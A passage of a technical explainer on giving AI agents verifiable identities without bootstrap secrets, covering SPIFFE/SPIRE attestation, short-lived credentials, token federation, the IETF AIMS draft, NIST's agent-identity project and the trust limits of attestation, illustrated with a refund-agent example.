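# Verifiable identity for AI agents without bootstrap secrets

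## What is an agent identity, and why is the first secret a problem?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until a task is done. The tools are mostly other programs, such as an order database, a payment processor or a mailbox. The people who run these programs want to know which agent is calling and what it is allowed to do. The usual solution is to put a password or key inside the agent before it starts. Security engineers call this a bootstrap secret, or secret zero, because it is the first secret the software needs to obtain all its others. Work on verifiable agent identity aims to remove this secret by letting a service check which program is calling, using evidence that nobody had to put in the program beforehand.

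Most of the technology for verifying an agent's identity is older than agents. Engineers built it for workloads, meaning any running software that needs to identify itself, such as a process, a container or a virtual machine.

Suppose a company runs a refund agent on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises containers across a group of machines. The company's systems form the trust domain example.org, which is a set of workloads whose identities come from one authority. A support worker named Alice asks the agent to read order 1042 and refund the customer at most $50, so the agent has to call an order service and a payment service. Neither service has any record of this copy of the agent, because Kubernetes started it less than a minute ago and will delete it when the work is done.

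### Identifier, credential, authentication, authorization

The refund agent needs an identifier, which is only a name, unique within the trust domain and stable enough to use in logs and access rules. Under SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, the name might be `spiffe://example.org/refund-agent`. Anybody can type that name, so the agent needs a credential to show that the name is its own. A credential is data that lets a workload prove an identity or exercise a permission. Authentication is the payment service's check of the credential when the agent calls. Authorization is the decision about whether this caller may take this action. Of the four, only authorization involves order 1042 and the $50 limit.

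People often treat authentication and authorization as one step, and API keys encourage this. An API key is a long random string that a service gives to a customer and then accepts with each request. Having the key both admits the caller and determines what the caller may do. When the two steps are separate, the payment service can be quite sure that the refund agent is calling and still refuse a refund on order 1043.

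### Signatures, certificates and tokens

Most modern software credentials rely on public-key signatures. A program generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it can give to anyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one without the private key is infeasible. The program can therefore prove that it controls the private key without sending it.

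A public key has no name attached, so an authority signs a certificate, a small file stating that the key belongs to a given identifier until a given date. The order service needs only the authority's public key to check the certificate of every workload in example.org.

A JSON Web Token, or JWT, is a signed statement compact enough to fit inside a web request. Its fields usually include the issuer, the subject, the service it is meant for (the audience) and the time it expires. The signature shows that the issuer wrote those fields and that nobody has altered them since, but not who is presenting the token. Like an API key, a JWT sent on its own is a bearer credential, which means it works for whoever holds it. The alternative is proof of possession, in which the caller must also show control of a private key tied to the credential, so a copied token alone is not enough.

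Mutual TLS is a common way to do this. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and ordinarily only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides do, and each signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. But many companies put proxies and load balancers between their services, and these end one TLS connection and open another, so the payment service receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends signing each request in such cases, because the signature passes through a proxy intact. An eavesdropper could still resend a captured request, so deployments add short expiry times, a named audience and a unique number that the receiver can check for repeats.

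Proof of possession has an important limit for agents. It stops someone who has copied a token, but not someone who has copied the private key or can get the agent's own process to sign.

### What a key in a file costs

Suppose the company takes the quick route and pastes the payment processor's API key into the refund agent's configuration file. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such keys ending up unencrypted in configuration files, markdown files and logs that many people can read. A copied key works until someone replaces it, which may take years. Some payment companies sell restricted keys, so the post's description of API keys as giving broad, unscoped access is a little sweeping. But a key that worked only for order 1042 and only for the next ten minutes would no longer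 be a static key in any useful sense.

A credential that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in last month's log, but a thief who gets it fresh can use a script to issue many refunds before it expires. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works, while making the copy itself useless requires proof of possession.

Sharing a key also makes actions harder to attribute. Suppose a nightly reporting job and two developers' laptops use the same key as the refund agent. The payment processor's log then records all four callers as one, and after a bad refund nobody can show which of them made it. Giving each program its own key would help until somebody copied one. Giving the agent Alice's password would be worse, because the log would record the agent's actions as hers. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity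 of the person or system that operates it, so that the record can identify both the agent and its operator.

Static keys cause operators the most trouble when they have to be revoked. To withdraw the shared key, the company must find every copy and replace them all at roughly the same moment, or something breaks, so people put it off. With a short-lived credential, the company can stop renewing it and wait for it to expire. Kasselman and colleagues present this as an alternative to explicit revocation, and add that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials. That second claim seems too strong. Automation prevents outages caused by someone forgetting to renew a certificate, but it makes every agent depend on the issuer. If the issuer is down for longer than a credential lasts, the agents stop working.

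### How common static keys are

The best-known figures concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that connects the agent to an outside service and often holds the credential for that service. *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a study by the security company Astrix (Skverer, 2025), reported that about 53% of some 5,200 open-source MCP servers relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act for them at another service without giving it their password.

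Skverer's team found 5,205 repositories on GitHub, downloaded each one's README file, and had a language model classify what it said about credentials. They did not inspect code or running servers. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, so the percentages are probably based on closer to 3,600 servers than 5,200. The model classified another 26.4% as "unknown" because the README mentioned credentials but the model could not tell which kind. Those three shares add up to 87.9%, which matches the study's separate finding that 88% of servers need a credential. Static keys would then account for about 60% of those servers.

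The unknowns make the exact shares uncertain. If all of them were static keys, the static-key share would be 79%; if all were OAuth, static keys would still lead by 53% to 35%. So the ranking looks reliable, assuming the model sorted the rest correctly. The sample also leaned towards popular repositories, which Skverer thinks makes the estimate cautious. Astrix sells software for managing such credentials and launched a free tool alongside the study, so it had some interest in finding a problem.

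The pattern has two explanations, which call for different fixes. Skverer attributes it to the first sample servers, which used long-lived personal tokens or a plain database username and password, and which thousands of developers copied before the official examples improved. The practice had many chances to spread, since one public directory grew from 714 servers in January 2025 to 16,098 in July, according to Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) gives a reason that better examples cannot fix. MCP gained OAuth support in March 2025, but many of the services behind the servers do not offer it, so developers who want to connect to them have to ask users for an API key.

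These counts are more than a year old, and MCP was less than a year old when Skverer published. The evidence for 2026 is qualitative. NIST drew on public comments and talks with companies that build and deploy agents. It said that giving agents long-lived keys is still often the fastest way to get a first version working, and that people commonly share their own passwords with agents.

### AIMS

The main attempt to set out a replacement is a draft by Pieter Kasselman (Defakto Security), Jeff Lombardo (AWS), Yaroslav Rosomakho (Zscaler), Brian Campbell (Ping Identity), Nick Steele (OpenAI) and Aaron Parecki (Okta). The first version, from March 2026, listed only the first four. Most of the six work for companies that sell identity or security products. This is normal in standards work, but their employers may benefit from what the draft recommends.

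Kasselman and colleagues call their model an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. It is a layered list of functions, not a product or protocol, and each layer depends on those beneath it. Identifiers are at the bottom, followed by credentials, credential provisioning, authentication and authorization, with monitoring, policy and compliance around them. For nearly every layer, they point to a standard that already exists or that a working group is close to finishing. They can do this because they define an agent as "a workload that iteratively interacts with a Large Language Model" and a set of tools. If an agent is a workload, the methods engineers already use to identify workloads should also work for agents, though not everyone accepts that premise. The model requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier, and a credential that is cryptographically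 bound to it and has an explicit expiry time. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" because such keys have no cryptographic binding, convey no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

The draft went to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and to its working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). *WIMSE Interim* (Stride and Richer, 2026) contains the minutes of the group's discussion on 3 June. Kasselman, who also co-chairs the group, complained of an "illusion that everything is new" and of a tendency to invent special protocols for AI. Most speakers supported the work. Paul Carleton, speaking from the MCP side, reported that every conversation with large companies turned to how agents should authenticate. Yaron Sheffer also supported it,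 but thought the text read like a "shopping list of standards" and left unclear how the WIMSE and OAuth parts fit together, especially for authorization. His criticism is fair, because the draft's whole method is to combine existing standards. The chairs delayed a formal call for adoption because the group had older documents to finish.

The group adopted the text by Kasselman and colleagues over the summer, and by 9 September the IETF's public tracker listed it as replaced by a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The definition and requirements above come from version 03, dated 6 July, the last under the old name. Adoption means that the group has taken the text as a starting point, and the IETF asks people to cite any such draft only as work in progress.

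Discussion of the subject has since spread beyond WIMSE. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, found it a recurring theme at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, where it also came up in the OAuth group and in a new session on tracing delegation. She asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for.

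### NIST's project

NIST began with guidance for companies. On 5 February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. Comments closed on 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for Galluzzo's (2026) November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

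The results so far are preparatory. The August post on bad practices opened a series, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) continued it on 27 October. Its title uses the same term as the IETF draft. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments, and NCCoE is accepting more on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the page now uses for AI. The draft project description has not yet been published. A company that wants to build the refund agent this winter can get warnings and principles from NIST, but no worked design for agents.

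### The key to the vault

The standard advice to a company with keys in its configuration files is to move them into a vault, a service that stores secrets, releases them to approved callers and logs each release. The free tool that Astrix launched with its study does this for MCP servers. According to Skverer, the tool fetches the server's key from Amazon's secret store at startup and passes it on in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. This removes the payment key from the file, but the refund agent, or the tool acting for it, now needs a credential to authenticate to the vault. If that credential is stored in the configuration file, the file still contains a secret, and the new one may give access to much more than the old one did.

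Other ways of protecting or delivering the credential do not help much. If the company encrypts the file, the agent needs the decryption key. If the deployment system supplies the vault credential at startup, the deployment system needs a credential of its own. Building the secret into the container image is worse, because anyone who can download the image can read the secret. An operator could type in a password at each start, which works for one server in a locked room but not for containers that Kubernetes replaces automatically at any hour. A vault is still useful because it gives the company a log and a single place to change a key, but there is always one more key outside it.

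Public-key cryptography partly solves the problem. The refund agent can generate its own key pair when it starts, so nobody has to deliver a private key to it. But it still needs a certificate. The authority for example.org has to decide whether to sign one, and any program able to reach the authority could ask it to bind a new public key to the name `refund-agent`. Kasselman and colleagues divide provisioning into a first issue and later renewals. Renewal is easier because an agent could use its current key to authenticate its next request, whereas at the first issue it has no earlier key to use.

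So evidence of the program's identity has to come from something else. A newly started container holds only what others put into it, but Kubernetes records which container it launched, from which image and on which machine, and the operating system can determine which process opened a given connection. Engineers call such evidence attestation when it comes from a source other than the program itself and the authority checks it before issuing a credential. Kasselman and colleagues base the first credential on checks of this kind. They list possible evidence ranging from hardware measurements to an operator's unsupported assertion, but require none of it in particular. Each deployment therefore chooses its own evidence, and that choice determines whether it still needs a first secret. The paper's working example is SPIFFE.

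## How can a program obtain an identity without being given a secret?

Joe Beda, one of the founding engineers of Kubernetes, proposed SPIFFE in 2016. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020) explains that he wanted to remove secret zero by having the operating system inspect a program that asks for an identity, so that the program would not have to present a credential. Software that the company trusts can combine what the kernel (the core of the operating system) reports about the calling process with Kubernetes' record of the container. It can then verify the refund agent's identity and issue it a credential before the agent has done anything.

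Google, Netflix and Facebook had already built similar systems for their own use. SPIFFE was an attempt to agree on one design that would work across companies and clouds, and its developers wrote the SPIRE software to implement it.

### SPIFFE IDs and SVIDs

A SPIFFE ID consists of the prefix `spiffe://`, the name of the trust domain and a path that the company chooses. The path can contain almost anything, but Feldman and colleagues advise against putting access rules in it. A name like `spiffe://example.org/refund-agent/max-50-dollars` would have to change whenever the limit changed, and so would every rule that mentioned the name.

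A SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID) is the credential that carries the name. It contains exactly one SPIFFE ID and a signature from the trust domain's authority. An X.509-SVID is an ordinary certificate with a matching private key, so the refund agent can use it for mutual TLS. A JWT-SVID is a bearer credential, so SPIFFE requires it to specify an audience, have an expiry time and be sent only over secure channels. Feldman and colleagues recommend X.509-SVIDs wherever possible and JWT-SVIDs where something like a load balancer interrupts the TLS connection.

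To check either kind, the order service needs the trust bundle, the set of public keys for example.org. The bundle is not secret, but it has to be correct, because anyone who could add a key to the order service's copy could sign identities that the service would accept.

### How SPIRE issues an SVID

SPIRE has a central server and a node agent on every machine that runs identified workloads. The server holds the trust domain's signing key. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the server generates its own key and certificate when it first starts, unless the company has connected it to an existing certificate authority.

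A workload receives an identity only after someone registers it. A registration entry contains the SPIFFE ID to issue, a list of selectors and a parent ID. Selectors are facts that must be true of the workload, such as the Unix user it runs as. The parent ID identifies the machine or group of machines where the workload may run, and so determines which node agents can request its identity.

When a node agent starts, it has to prove to the server which machine it is running on. This is called node attestation, and the evidence depends on the platform. If the evidence is valid, the server issues the node agent its own SVID, and the two communicate over mutual TLS from then on. The server sends the node agent only the entries that apply to its machine. For each entry, the node agent generates a key pair, sends the server a signing request and caches the certificate that comes back. The workload's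 private key never crosses the network (Vega, 2020, *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*).

The node agent then opens the Workload API, which on Linux is a socket, a connection point in the local file system. A caller presents no credential and needs no record of its own name. Segat (2026) notes in *Federating Trust Perimeters* that workloads must share a machine with their node agent because this interface is unauthenticated. The kernel can identify the process at the other end of a local socket, but not of a network connection.

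When a workload connects, workload attestation begins. The node agent gets the caller's process ID from the kernel and passes it to plugins that look up more facts. The Kubernetes plugin, for example, queries the kubelet, the program through which Kubernetes manages containers on each machine. The plugin can return the workload's namespace (a subdivision of the cluster) and its service account (a Kubernetes identity for software rather than a person). The node agent compares these facts with its entries, and the workload must match every selector in an entry to receive that identity. The facts must come from a source the workload cannot influence. Feldman and colleagues call a selector that the workload can manipulate "inherently insecure".

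After a match, the node agent returns the SVID, its private key and the trust bundle. The connection stays open so that the agent can deliver replacements. By default, the agent renews a certificate halfway through its lifetime, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*.

### The refund agent gets its SVID

Suppose an administrator at the company wrote this entry last month, when the refund agent went into production:

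```
SPIFFE ID   spiffe://example.org/refund-agent
Parent ID   spiffe://example.org/support-cluster
Selectors   k8s:ns:support
            k8s:sa:refund-agent
            k8s:container-image:registry.example.org/refund-agent@sha256:7c1e...
Lifetime    3600 seconds
```

The parent ID covers the machines in the support cluster. The selectors require the namespace `support`, the service account `refund-agent` and a specific container image, identified by its hash.

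At 10:00 Kubernetes starts a container to handle Alice's request, with no identity key or password in it. The refund agent in the container connects to the Workload API, and the node agent gets the refund agent's process ID from the kernel and its Kubernetes details from the kubelet. All three selectors match, so the node agent returns the SVID it last renewed for this entry at 9:50. That SVID expires at 10:50, and the node agent will send a replacement at about 10:20. The refund agent can now open a mutual TLS connection to the order service, which checks the SVID against the trust bundle and reads the SPIFFE ID.

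The SVID contains nothing about Alice, order 1042 or the $50 limit. Vega lists authorization as outside the scope of both SPIFFE and SPIRE. An outside payment processor may also still require an API key. The refund agent can then use its SVID to authenticate to a vault and fetch the key, which Vega describes as a common arrangement. The API key still exists, but nobody has to put a second key in the container to unlock the vault.

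Suppose a developer starts a debugging container in the same namespace under the default service account. If the socket is available inside that container, the program there can call the Workload API just as the refund agent did. The node agent finds the right namespace but the wrong service account and image. No entry matches, so it refuses the request. Claiming to be the refund agent wouldn't help the program, because the node agent decides based on the selectors. An exact copy of the refund agent in another cluster would fail too, since the node agents there never received the entry.

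Every new release has a new hash, so with the strict image selector, the deployment system must update the entry before it starts new containers, or they will fail as the debugging container did. Leaving out the selector avoids these updates, but then any image running in that namespace under that service account can obtain the refund agent's identity.

### How the node agent proves where it is running

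The refund agent needed no secret because the node agent could identify it. But the node agent also had to get its first SVID, and whether that requires a secret depends on the method of node attestation.

On Amazon's cloud, a virtual machine can fetch a signed identity document from its local metadata service. The node agent forwards the document to the server, which checks Amazon's signature and queries AWS for more details about the machine, such as its security groups and tags. The server needs its own AWS permissions to do this, as Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* (2026) explains. Google's equivalent is a signed token that the server can check without looking up the machine. If the company wants the extra details and runs its SPIRE server outside Google's cloud, the server may need a stored key to query Google, which would reintroduce a static secret.

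By default, any process on a Google machine can fetch the token, so another program could present it to the server and obtain every identity registered for that machine. SPIFFE's *Server plugin* page for Google describes a countermeasure called trust on first use, in which the server accepts one attestation per machine and rejects all later ones. SPIRE also applies this rule to Amazon's documents. The rule does not prevent another program from attesting first, but it makes the theft visible, because the real node agent then cannot start and both it and the server log the failure.

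SPIFFE describes the failure as easy to detect, while Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* (2026) calls it confusing, because an ordinary restart can cause it too. A node agent that keeps its private key only in memory loses the key when it restarts and has to attest again, but the server refuses. The notes suggest deleting the machine's record on the server and letting the agent try again. An operator who does this after every restart may eventually do it after a real theft, without reading the log. Storing the node agent's key on disk reduces false alarms but leaves a private key in a file.

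In a Kubernetes cluster, the node agent usually runs in a container and can present a token that Kubernetes has signed for its service account. The server checks the token with the Kubernetes API and, according to the plugin's documentation on pkg.go.dev, rejects service accounts not on its list. Kubernetes can also bind a token to a pod, a group of containers that it starts together. Under *KEP-1205*, the design proposal for this feature, the token is valid only while the pod exists. No one has to deliver a secret to the machine, but a SPIRE server outside the cluster needs a configuration file for that cluster's API, and such files usually contain a credential.

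No cloud provider can vouch for a company's own hardware, but many machines have a TPM, a security chip that can use a private key without releasing it. SPIRE's plugin requires the company to have already installed a device certificate for a key in the chip, as InfraCloud's *Device & Workload Authentication using TPM, SPIRE & Envoy* explains. SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes the checks. The chip certifies that it holds the device key, signs a fresh random number with that key and then decrypts a message that no other chip can open. The number changes each time, so replaying an earlier exchange does not work. SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key* describes a variant that uses the key the manufacturer put in the chip, so the company does not have to install a certificate on every machine, though it still needs a way to tell its own chips from everybody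 else's.

The fallback is a join token, a random string that the server generates and an operator gives to the node agent. The token is a bootstrap secret, but a fairly low-risk one, since it expires as soon as the node agent uses it and nobody can reuse it. Microsoft's notes suggest join tokens or a custom plugin for AWS Lambda, AWS Fargate and Google Cloud Run, where SPIRE's usual cloud methods do not work. These services start new instances automatically, so another system would have to deliver a new token to each one, using its own credential.

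| Method | What the server relies on | What remains to be set up or protected | Can the machine attest again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity document (AWS, Google) | The provider's signature and records | Sometimes a cloud credential for the server | No, first use only |
| Kubernetes token | The cluster's signing key and API | A credential for the API, if the server is outside the cluster | Yes |
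| TPM with device certificate | A key in the chip and the company's certificate authority | Enrolment of every machine | Yes |
| Join token | The person or system that delivered it | The token, until the node agent uses it | No, single use |

The difference in the last column matters again at renewal. A node agent's certificate has the same default lifetime as a workload's, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. Since SPIRE 1.10, node agents have had to renew by attesting again if their attestation method allows it (*github spiffe/spire v1.10.0*). With other methods, they use their current certificate to get the next one. If a machine that joined with a token loses contact with the server until its certificate expires, someone has to give it a new token.

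The node agent must also verify that it has reached the real server, so it needs the trust bundle before its first connection. An operator can copy the bundle to the machine or have the node agent download it from a secure web address. SPIRE has an option to skip this check, but SPIFFE provides it only for testing and development because an attacker on the network could then impersonate the server. A company that removes secrets from its machines therefore still has to configure them correctly.

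### Token federation in build pipelines and clouds

Build pipelines, the automated systems that test and deploy a company's code, have the same problem as the refund agent. Companies used to store an AWS key in the settings of their GitHub pipelines so that jobs could make changes in their AWS accounts. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) describes the replacement, in which GitHub gives each job a signed token stating the repository, branch, commit and workflow file. The job sends the token to AWS, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the repository and branch with a rule the company has written. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials for one role.

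Google Cloud introduced the term workload identity federation for this practice in 2021, according to Segat. As in SPIRE, the platform that started the program confirms its identity, but with federation the company does not have to run a server or node agents. However, the company can write rules only about the fields that the platform signs, and it has to register each outside issuer by hand.

Clouds accept each other's tokens in the same way. A program on a Google machine can present its Google-signed token to Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and receive a Microsoft token without storing a Microsoft key. Entra compares the token's issuer, subject and audience with a record created by the company using Entra. Every Google customer's tokens have the same issuer, so Entra relies mainly on the subject to tell them apart. The subject must be the service account's numeric ID, and Microsoft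 warns in its notes that the exchange fails if someone enters the account's email address instead. Microsoft also says there that ordinary AWS machines have no suitable token, and recommends going through another Amazon service. That advice looks out of date, since SPIRL's *AWS Web Identity Token* describes a token that AWS issues directly once the feature is switched on for the account.

Avirneni argues that pipelines should move from platform tokens to SPIFFE. He makes a fair complaint that rules based on a branch name break when someone reorganizes the pipeline. He also objects that companies have to map every repository to a role, but his own SPIFFE example uses a similar mapping, from one SPIFFE ID to one AWS role. A company using SPIFFE would still have to maintain those mappings, and registration entries as well.

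The two approaches also work together. Avirneni shows that AWS can accept a JWT-SVID in place of GitHub's token. In the other direction, pkg.go.dev's *spire-identity-exchange* page documents software that checks GitHub, GitLab or Kubernetes tokens and turns their contents into SPIRE selectors.

If the refund agent only had to call cloud services, federation would probably be enough. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes, for example, it could exchange its Kubernetes token directly at Entra. SPIRE becomes more attractive when the company's own services need to authenticate one another over mutual TLS, or when its workloads run on several platforms.

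### What SPIRE costs to run

SPIRE replaces many secrets with a system that somebody has to operate. Every machine needs a node agent with enough access to inspect other programs. On OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, the default security rules forbid this access, so an administrator has to grant an exception. The server can issue any identity in the trust domain, so Feldman and colleagues recommend running it on separate hardware from the workloads. Larger installations need several servers. These can share a database, though Vega says this can be difficult to manage across regions or cloud providers. They can also be chained, with a central server authorizing regional ones to issue certificates.

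Short lifetimes also require more signing. In a trust domain with 10,000 machines and 20 identities on each, renewing one-hour certificates at the halfway point means signing 200,000 of them every 30 minutes, or about 111 a second.

They also limit how long the company can manage without the server. Node agents can keep supplying cached SVIDs during an outage, but a certificate that was just about to be renewed has only 30 minutes left. After repeated failures, a node agent may wait up to four minutes between attempts, so the company can count on surviving an outage of about 26 minutes. SPIRE has a setting for longer outages, but it only takes full effect with certificates that last at least 36 hours, and a stolen key would then remain useful for much longer.

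The work of introducing SPIRE may cost more than the computing it requires. Feldman and colleagues, some of whom maintain SPIRE and whose book Hewlett Packard Enterprise sponsored, are fairly open about this. Security, development and operations teams have to agree on who writes the entries, who changes the applications and who responds when something breaks. Services have to be adapted to use SVIDs or given a proxy that handles them. Older systems may need a gateway, and the service behind it then receives the gateway's identity instead of the original caller's. Segat emphasizes that once this is done, one engineer can manage thousands of certificates with a few configuration objects. That benefit justifies the work for a company with thousands of workloads, but probably not for one with a single cluster and three agents.

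### Does it suit short-lived agents?

Some people who work on agent identity think SPIRE suits agents poorly. Prakash (2026), who proposes a rival protocol called AIP, argues that SPIRE needs dedicated infrastructure and issues certificates too slowly for agents created on the fly. Prakash concedes that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than AIP for static Kubernetes workloads. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager company 1Password, told VentureBeat that using SPIFFE and SPIRE for agents was "force-fitting a square peg into a round hole". In a Stack Overflow podcast (2026), she discussed how swarms of short-lived agents complicate attribution. By contrast, HashiCorp, which sells a widely used vault, says SPIFFE's short-lived identities can keep pace with agents that start and stop quickly.

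The complaint about speed seems overstated. Prakash gives no timing for SPIRE to support it, and in the refund example the certificate was in the node agent's cache before the container started. Kubernetes could replace that container a hundred times a day without anyone changing the registration entry. A delay arises when every copy of an agent needs its own SPIFFE ID, because the deployment system has to create an entry for each copy and node agents check for new entries every five seconds by default. A few seconds hardly matter to an agent that works for ten minutes, but they would seriously slow one that otherwise finishes in two seconds.

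Attribution is the harder problem. Two copies of the refund agent on the same machine match the same entry and receive the same cached certificate and key, so the order service cannot tell them apart. Separate entries can solve this if the copies have different selectors. But some systems run dozens of agents as tasks inside one process. SPIRE identifies processes, so all those agents get the same identity.

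SPIRE has two interfaces for workloads that a node agent cannot identify in the usual way. The Delegated Identity API lets a trusted program obtain SVIDs for other workloads, and SPIFFE warns that the program can then impersonate any of them. The newer, still experimental Broker API accepts a reference to a process or a Kubernetes object, and the node agent looks up the selectors. A company that records each AI agent as a Kubernetes object could use this to give each one its own name. Neither interface would separate AI agents that share a process, because any of them could potentially read another's private key from memory. Those agents need to run in separate processes or containers before separate identities can reliably distinguish them.

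A company may not need an identity for every task. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) notes that SPIRE is designed for long-lived workloads that register at deployment, and it rejects issuing a SPIFFE certificate to every user because people log in and out too often. It instead uses a certificate to identify the calling service and a token to identify the user that service is acting for. A compromised service cannot forge the token, and an attacker who steals a token still needs a valid certificate to get past mutual TLS. The refund agent could then keep one SPIFFE ID across thousands of containers, while a separate token tied each request to Alice or whichever colleague had made it.

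## What does attestation prove, and whom must one still trust?

When the payment service accepts the refund agent's SVID, it relies on several systems that it cannot inspect. The SPIRE server relied on the node agent, the node agent relied on the kernel and the kubelet, and all of them ran on hardware in another company's data center. If one of them supplied false information, the wrong program would hold a certificate that still passes every check. Special hardware can shorten the list of parties that the company has to trust, but it adds the chip maker to that list.

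### The roles in RFC 9334

*RFC 9334*, a January 2023 IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties in such a check. The attester is the machine or program being checked, and it produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the judgement to decide whether to deal with the attester. To judge the evidence, the verifier needs reference values (the measurements it should expect from approved software) and usually a statement from the manufacturer that the hardware can be trusted to measure and sign.

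Suppose the company wants its payment service to deal only with refund agents on machines that run approved software. It sets up a verifier, and the exchange goes like this:

1. At 10:00 the refund agent's machine contacts the verifier, which replies with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. A protected component of the machine takes the hash of the software it has measured, adds the nonce and signs both. The signed statement is the evidence.
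3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the hash with the reference value that the company's build system recorded when it built the software.
4. Everything matches, so the verifier signs a result that is valid until 10:10.
5. The refund agent presents the result to the payment service, which checks the verifier's signature and applies its own rules.

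Birkholz and colleagues call this the passport model, because the attester carries a document from one authority and can show it to several relying parties. In the background-check model, the refund agent would instead give its evidence to the payment service, which would forward it to the verifier. With the passport model, the payment service doesn't have to handle each chip maker's evidence format. An SVID is roughly a passport, with SPIRE acting as the verifier. But an SVID normally carries only a name, so the payment service cannot tell how strong the evidence behind it was.

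The protected component in step 2 must be out of the measured software's reach, or that software could forge evidence about itself. The nonce shows that the signature is newer than 10:00, but the measurement may be much older. A machine that started on 1 November and has run ever since would sign the hash it recorded that day, so the verifier would receive a new signature on a month-old measurement. Birkholz and colleagues warn about this gap and add that a machine's state can change just after it produces the evidence.

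### When an attacker controls the machine

No hardware signs the facts that SPIRE gathers about a workload. SPIRE's developers examined the consequences in 2018 in *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)* (Cappos, Gilman and colleagues). The analysis covers attacks by and against the server, the node agents and the workloads, and the abilities each attack would require. It assumes every node agent already has a correct identity, so it leaves out node attestation.

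The participants then scored each attack for impact and likelihood, took the median score for each, and multiplied the two medians. *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part Two)*, by Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, reports that nine of the ten highest-ranking attacks followed from the architecture and required no software flaw. The top four all began with a hostile SPIRE server. The team considered splitting the signing work so that no single machine could do it alone, but decided it was not worth the added complexity.

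These scores are the opinions of a few people about version 0.6.1, so the exact order doesn't mean much. The concern about the server still applies, because the server still holds the signing key. Vega adds that somebody who takes over the server's database could register their own workloads or add their own keys to the trust bundle. Vega suggests using several small trust domains instead of one large one to contain such damage. The company could, for instance, put its payment systems and test clusters in separate domains.

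A compromised machine does less damage than a compromised server but is more likely. Its node agent holds cached SVIDs for every workload the machine may host. In 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what an attacker could do with root, or full administrative control, on a Kubernetes machine. In a test cluster, the researchers got the node agent to issue another workload's valid SVID to their own process. They concluded that companies should assume root on a machine gives access to every identity scoped to that machine. They had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

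Unit 42 attributes the finding to SPIRE's assumption that the machine is trustworthy, and recommends hardening the machines, restricting root access, prohibiting privileged containers and access to the host, and relying less on weak selectors. The first three make it harder to become root. Stricter selectors help against an ordinary container that requests the wrong identity, but they probably do little against root, since Unit 42 concludes that root yields every identity on the machine. Short SVID lifetimes also help less than usual, because an attacker who still controls the machine can obtain a new SVID when the old one expires.

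The company can control how many identities each machine may request. Suppose the support cluster has 40 machines and the refund agent normally runs on two of them. The parent ID in the registration entry covers the whole cluster, so anyone with root access to any of the 40 can obtain the refund agent's identity. If the company reserves four machines for payment work and restricts the parent ID to those, root access to the other 36 is no longer enough. The company then has to make Kubernetes place the refund agent on those four machines, and refunds stop if all four fail.

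Another response is to give every group of workloads its own virtual machine and node agent. *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE*, the documentation for Edera's commercial isolation product, describes such a design and calls each virtual machine a zone. Each zone has its own kernel, whereas containers on an ordinary machine share one. When the node agent inside a zone requests an identity from the SPIRE server, the server checks with Edera's software on the host, which confirms that it launched the zone and supplies hashes of the zone's kernel and initial file system. A registration entry can require those exact hashes.

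Root access inside one zone should then expose only that zone's identities. This requires many more node agents, and in Edera's product the feature is still in alpha and off by default. The company still has to trust the host, because the host's software supplies the hashes.

### Measured boot

SPIRE's checks of a machine's TPM, its security chip, establish which chip is answering, but not what software the machine has booted. Measured boot fills that gap. Each stage of startup computes a hash of the next stage before running it and sends the hash to the TPM, which adds it to a register. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it:

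```
new value = H(old value || m)
```

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, m is the hash of the next component, and the two bars mean joining the values end to end. Suppose a machine's firmware starts a bootloader, which starts the kernel, and the register begins at zero:

```
P0 = 0
P1 = H(P0 || H(bootloader))
P2 = H(P1 || H(kernel))
```

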